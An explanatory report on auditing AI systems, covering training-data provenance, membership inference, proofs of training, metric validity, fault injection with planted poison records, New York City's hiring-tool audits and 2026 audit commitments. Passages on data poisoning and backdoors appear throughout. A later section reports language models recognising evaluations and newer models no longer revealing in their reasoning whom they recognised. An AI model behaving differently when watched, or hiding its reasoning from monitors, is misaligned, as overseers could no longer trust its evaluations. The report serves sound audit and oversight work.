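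Neither method shows that the agency trained its model on that file, or that it used no other data. A log of which program read which files, and when, helps establish both. The team that trains the model should not be able to edit the log.

#### Auditor access

An auditor with access to the data can check a random sample of records against the documentation. If 1% of the records are misdescribed, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor can't find undeclared data by sampling the declared data, so the audit should also cover storage systems, purchase records and download logs.

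Judging by their scores in the 2025 transparency index, at most two of the 13 companies earned the point for giving an outside party direct access to their training data.

For a small model, the auditor can also repeat the training. The auditor uses the agency's files, code, settings and random seed to train a second copy of the screening model, then compares the two models' scores on 1,000 applications. If the scores match, the record almost certainly contains everything that shaped the model. If they differ, either the record is wrong or the software or hardware has changed.

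#### Testing whether a model saw a text

An outsider without access to the training data can test the model itself. A language model usually assigns slightly higher probability to text from its training data than to similar new text. A membership inference test measures this probability and classifies the text as "seen" if it is unusually high.

Suppose the test correctly identifies 5% of the articles that were in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of those that were not. If a developer used one in 100 of a publisher's articles, only about 5% of the flagged articles would have been in the training data. The test would also miss 95% of the articles the developer used, so a negative result is very weak evidence that an article was not used.

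Testing many articles together works better than testing one. If the developer used none of 1,000 articles, the test should flag about 10. If it used all of them, the test should flag about 50, a difference much too large to be chance. A result near 50 would give the publisher strong evidence that the developer used the collection, although the publisher would not know for certain which articles were used.

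This reasoning depends on knowing the false positive rate, which is difficult to measure. The publisher needs similar articles that the model can't have been trained on. If it uses newer articles, the test may detect their date rather than whether they were in the training data. In 2024 Duan and colleagues tried several membership tests on language models with public training data and up to 12 billion parameters. In most settings the tests barely beat guessing, and some apparent successes came from differences in date. They suggest that models train on so much text, and on each piece so few times, that a single text leaves little trace.

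A publisher that plans ahead can avoid the comparison problem. It generates 1,000 random strings, hides one chosen at random in its web pages, and later measures how predictable each string is to the model. If the model never trained on the pages, the hidden string has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most predictable. But the developer's filters may remove the string before training, and the publisher needs the model's word probabilities, which many commercial products don't provide.

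#### Proofs of training

Repeating a large language model's whole training run is too expensive, but an auditor can repeat parts of it using a method that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training, along with the data used between them, and commits to all of this in advance with hashes. The auditor picks some intervals, reruns them, and checks that each ends at the next saved copy. The auditor can also test whether each copy predicts the data it has just trained on unusually well, as it should.

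The number of reruns needed depends on how much cheating the auditor wants to detect. If the developer saved 100 intervals and used undeclared data in five of them, rerunning 10 at random has a 42% chance of including at least one of the five. A 95% chance requires 45 reruns, nearly half the computation of the original training.

Small changes are the hardest to detect. Chips can give slightly different results each time, so the auditor has to accept small mismatches, which might let a dishonest developer hide a little undeclared data. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues would fit in one interval. This kind of proof is therefore better at confirming the main sources of data than at ruling out a backdoor.

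The auditor also has to see the data, and developers may refuse to share it. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could prove that it trained a model on data matching a given hash, without revealing the data. In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced such proofs for an image model with 10 million parameters, at about 15 minutes per training step. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and the largest language models have many thousands of times more parameters.

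## Checking that the metrics can be trusted

Like its training-data records, the benefit agency's figures need checking. A recall of 80% is useful only if it measures what the agency says it measures, someone else would get about the same figure, and it would fall if the model got worse.

### Whether a metric measures what it claims

A metric has what researchers call construct validity if it measures what it is claimed to measure. Suppose the agency tells a minister that its model catches 80% of benefit fraud. The 80% is calculated correctly, but it is the model's recall for all applications with a material error, and most of those errors are honest mistakes. If 100 of the 1,000 errors are fraud and the model flags 45 of those 100, it catches only 45% of the fraud.

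The agency can test a metric's validity by listing what else should be true if it measures what it should, then checking those things. If investigators' findings identify wrong payments, most of the files they mark as errors should lead to a corrected payment, and tribunals should overturn few of those findings on appeal. If tribunals overturn a third of them, the agency's recall figure mostly measures how well the model predicts investigators' opinions.

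### Whether repeat measurements agree

The agency tests repeatability by giving a checker the same files again a few weeks later, without the earlier decisions. It can also test a language-model judge by running it twice on the same answers.

Agreement between different people is harder to achieve. Suppose two checkers separately examine the same 400 applications. Each finds 40 errors, but only 25 of those errors are on both lists. Both checkers would report that 10% of applications contain an error, and they agree on 370 of the 400 files, or 92.5%. That sounds good, but two people who each marked 10% of the files at random would agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

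kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two checkers agreed on 92.5% of the files, but they would have agreed on 82% by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement is (0.925 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They agreed on fewer than half of the 55 files that at least one of them marked as an error. The agency should go through the 30 disputed files with the checkers, tighten its definition of a material error, and repeat the test on new files.

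Two auditors should also calculate each metric separately from the same raw records. If 600 applicants without an error withdraw before the model scores them, one auditor might include them in the denominator of the false positive rate and get 6.7%, while the other might leave them out and get 7.1%. A difference like this usually means the metric specification is missing a rule.

### Planting known faults

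The most direct check, which engineers call fault injection, is to create a fault on purpose and see whether anyone notices. Suppose the agency has randomly checked 500 applications a month for two years. Software can draw artificial months from those 12,000 applications and from the full monthly records, then add a fault to some of the artificial months. The agency works only on copies, and whoever plants the faults does not tell the people who watch the charts.

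The exercise uses four kinds of fault:

- **Error rise:** from a randomly chosen month, software reverses enough of the model's correct decisions to raise the error rate from 8% to 10%.
- **Group gap:** software wrongly flags another 52 people in Group B each month, which widens the gap in false positive rates from 4.1 to 7.1 points.
- **Poison:** staff add 100 marked records with a harmless made-up phrase to a copy of the training file. Half repeat the same sentence, and half word it differently each time.
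- **Missing provenance:** staff delete the source of 500 records, all from one office in one month.

For each of the first two faults, the agency runs 20 replays with the fault and 20 without it, each 12 months long, and gives the team six months to detect the fault. The results are invented but consistent with the detection delays calculated earlier:

| Planted fault | Caught | Average delay when caught | False alarms |
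|---|---|---|---|
| Error rise | 17 of 20 replays | 3.5 months | 1 in 240 clean months |
| Group gap | 20 of 20 replays | 1.3 months | 0 in 240 clean months |
| Poison, same sentence | 50 of 50 records | 1 day | 168 clean records flagged |
| Poison, varied wording | 12 of 50 records | 1 day | The same 168 |
| Missing provenance, average for all offices | No | – | 0 |
| Missing provenance, each office separately | Yes | 1 month | 0 |

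The second poison row better shows how the filter would perform against a real attacker. Deleting the sources lowers average completeness only from 95.0% to 94.6%, so the agency notices the deletions only if it checks each office separately. If staff replaced the sources with false ones, completeness would not change, and an accuracy check of 200 records would have a 57% chance of including at least one false entry.

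With 20 replays, the true chance of catching the error rise within six months could be from about 64% to 95%. Running hundreds of replays takes little compute, so the agency has no reason to stop at 20. It should also release each label in the replay on the date it originally arrived. If labels take three months to arrive, the detection time rises from 3.5 months to 6.5.

Artificial months lack seasonal patterns, so the agency should run the charts on the 24 real months too. If the charts raise no false alarms in those months, that would show only that false alarms probably occur less than once every eight months. Once a year, the agency could send a planted alarm to the head of benefit payments to test whether the specified response happens. Afterwards, staff delete the marked records and confirm that the training file still has its original hash.

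### What corrupts a sound metric

A metric can pass all these tests and still become misleading once people's jobs depend on it. The screening team could raise recall by lowering the cut-off, but investigators can improve the figures without changing the model. Suppose managers set a target for precision, and investigators start to record borderline files as material errors. If they relabel 60 of the 600 wrong flags, precision rises from 57% to 61%, recall rises from 80% to 81%, and the false positive rate falls from 6.7% to 6.0%. All three metrics improve, but 60 more people each month have a wrongful finding against them. Blind rechecks by people without a target would reveal this, as would a rise in successful appeals.

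Auditors can also choose data that makes a system look good. Critics of hiring audits call this "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish the one that gives the result they want.

Test results can also mislead when the test differs from real use, as the gap between chatbots' API and website scores showed. Some language models behave differently when they detect a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

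Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave the most capable AI models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that the models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

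The benefit agency's screening model only scores forms, so this is not a concern for it. The agency can compare the assistant's error rate on test questions with its error rate in logged conversations. If the assistant is wrong 3% of the time in tests and 5% in real use on similar questions, the agency should report 5%. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, points out that sampling real conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen.

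### The Carnegie Mellon framework

All the checks so far are ones the agency can do itself. Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, designed an assurance process for outsiders. They set five requirements for it:

- It examines both how people built the system and what the system produces.
- It covers every stage, from the decision to use AI to monitoring, and everyone involved, including the people the system affects.
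- It gives assessors clear instructions.
- It recommends specific improvements.
- It has evidence that it is usable and effective.

An assessor interviews people in each role, collects the data, code, models and documents, and grades each part of the work on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The whole system then gets one of four grades, including one for inadequate access, so a company cannot pass by default if it withholds evidence.

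The researchers tried the process on two systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. The other was a housing allocation tool that a public agency was still testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. They also presented the framework for ten minutes to each of two experts from large financial services companies, then asked for their opinions.

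The interviews uncovered problems. A designer of the tagging tool said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for", because it had not properly consulted the staff who would use it. In the housing project, an end user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had also left gaps in what people remembered, which is a good reason to start assurance early.

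This is evidence that the interviews can find problems, but not that the framework makes systems better. Kim and colleagues collected no information on outcomes, such as the data used or the models' recorded performance, so they barely tested the half of the framework closest to the four measurements here. The team that designed the process also ran the pilots. The researchers say a proper test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years. A simpler first step would be to have two teams grade the same system separately and compare their grades. Even so, the pilots provide more evidence than most such tools have. The researchers cite a review in which about two-thirds had no evidence of usefulness.

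### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required independent audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, so its experience is better evidence of what outside audits achieve. Mayuga (2025), then head of the city department that enforces Local Law 144, told the city council that employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit.

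#### What auditors must compute

For tools that select candidates, auditors calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The law sets no minimum impact ratio and does not adopt the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool.

For tools that score candidates, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure has poor construct validity if the employer interviews only the top candidates. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and they are 140 men and 60 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 6% / 14% = 0.43.

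According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also let auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can exclude data from particular periods if they disclose the exclusion.

#### What the published audits contain

Few employers have published an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, published by early November 2024. They came from 31 organisations, including some that sell the tools. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because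 employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software.

The audits Gerchick and colleagues found also have serious weaknesses:

- **Auditors applied the formula differently.** In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the law requires. Suppose a very small group has a selection rate of 60%, men 50% and women 42%. An auditor who compares everyone with the small group gets a ratio of 0.70 for women. One who leaves that group out of the comparison gets 0.84.
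- **Demographic data was missing.** In 83% of audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose the selection rate is 50% for men and 40 out of 100 for women, a ratio of 0.8. If another 50 applicants are all women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%.
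- **Some data was invented.** The law allows test data when an employer has too little real data, and 16% of reports used it. In at least one, software had generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores treat every group alike on average, whatever the real tool does.
- **Some data came from other employers.** Auditors can pool data from several employers and jobs, so an audit may contain little or nothing about the employer that publishes it.

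Pooling results across jobs can hide large gaps between groups. Suppose a tool selects 60% of men and 30% of women for one job, and the reverse for another, with equal numbers of applicants. The pooled selection rate is 45% for both sexes, so the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 1.0, but within each job it is 0.5. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes a Stanford study which found that tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

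Of the published audits, 53% reported at least one ratio below 0.8, which is an unfavourable result. But one auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also describe problems with the law's metrics and data in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Their company makes software for these audits, so it has an interest in how cities write such laws.

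#### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department that enforces the law had checked 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

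The department relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. DLA Piper, which advises employers on complying with the law, expects more investigations and higher penalties. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale also expects more aggressive enforcement across the department's work under its new commissioner.

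Reviewers counted one problem in one review and 17 in another, so they disagreed about whether the published audits followed the rules. These counts give no direct evidence of how many hiring tools discriminate.

### Audit commitments in December 2026

Six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the companies agreed dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

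| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

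Three states passed laws on AI audits in 2026. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises them. Its publisher, Transparency Coalition, is a campaign group that supports such audits and advised on some of the bills. Illinois requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. California will develop standards for auditors, create a register and ban unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system.

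Little of this covers the four measurements:

| Scheme | Whose systems or work | Measurements covered |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers' hiring tools | Group differences, by sex and race only |
| White House accord | Six AI companies | None by name |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | None by name, though its cybersecurity rules might cover poisoning |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Depends on standards nobody has written yet |
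| Virginia HB 797 | AI auditors | None yet |

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems touch on error rates, demographic bias, data poisoning and training-data records, but they do not apply yet. A US benefit agency would have to commission most of its own audit. It could not treat its supplier's audit under the accord as evidence that the assistant gives correct answers.

### Whether outside auditors solve the problem

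The best argument for external audit is that insiders have reasons not to look closely. The Comptroller's staff found problems in documents that the city had already approved. External auditors can also have such reasons, particularly when the company they audit pays them.

**Independence.** Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls, agree to a narrow audit and then issue a favourable report. The objection is correct, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms.

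Evidence from outside AI suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid strongly affects whether they report honestly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in which factories were randomly assigned an auditor, a central fund paid the fee, and other inspectors rechecked some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it does not show which one mattered most. Local Law 144 and the accord both let the company choose its auditor.

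In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish and access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless as none. Chiodo also worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and are invited to staff drinks will become reluctant to criticise it. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law who directs a consultancy, called the arrangement a "recipe for cultural capture".

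Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from published findings, but not to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo and Edwards both distrust this. Letting a regulator read the full version would be a reasonable safeguard.

**Skill.** Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Few firms can offer that, and being on a register like California's is evidence of an auditor's competence only if applicants must pass a test. One such test would be to give applicants a system with planted faults and count how many they find. Measurement institutes already check laboratories by sending them samples with known contents. NPL's Centre for AI Measurement would be well placed to develop an equivalent for AI.

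**Time and cost.** Kim and colleagues found that time and money could limit the use of their process, and participants suggested keeping it for high-risk systems. Desai warns that expensive audits would shut out small developers. The benefit agency can limit both by asking its auditor to check the agency's measurements instead of repeating them all. The auditor could recheck 100 randomly chosen labels, recalculate each metric from the raw records and plant one fault of its own. At two hours a file, the rechecks would take 200 hours, while the agency already spends 3,000 hours a quarter checking unflagged applications.
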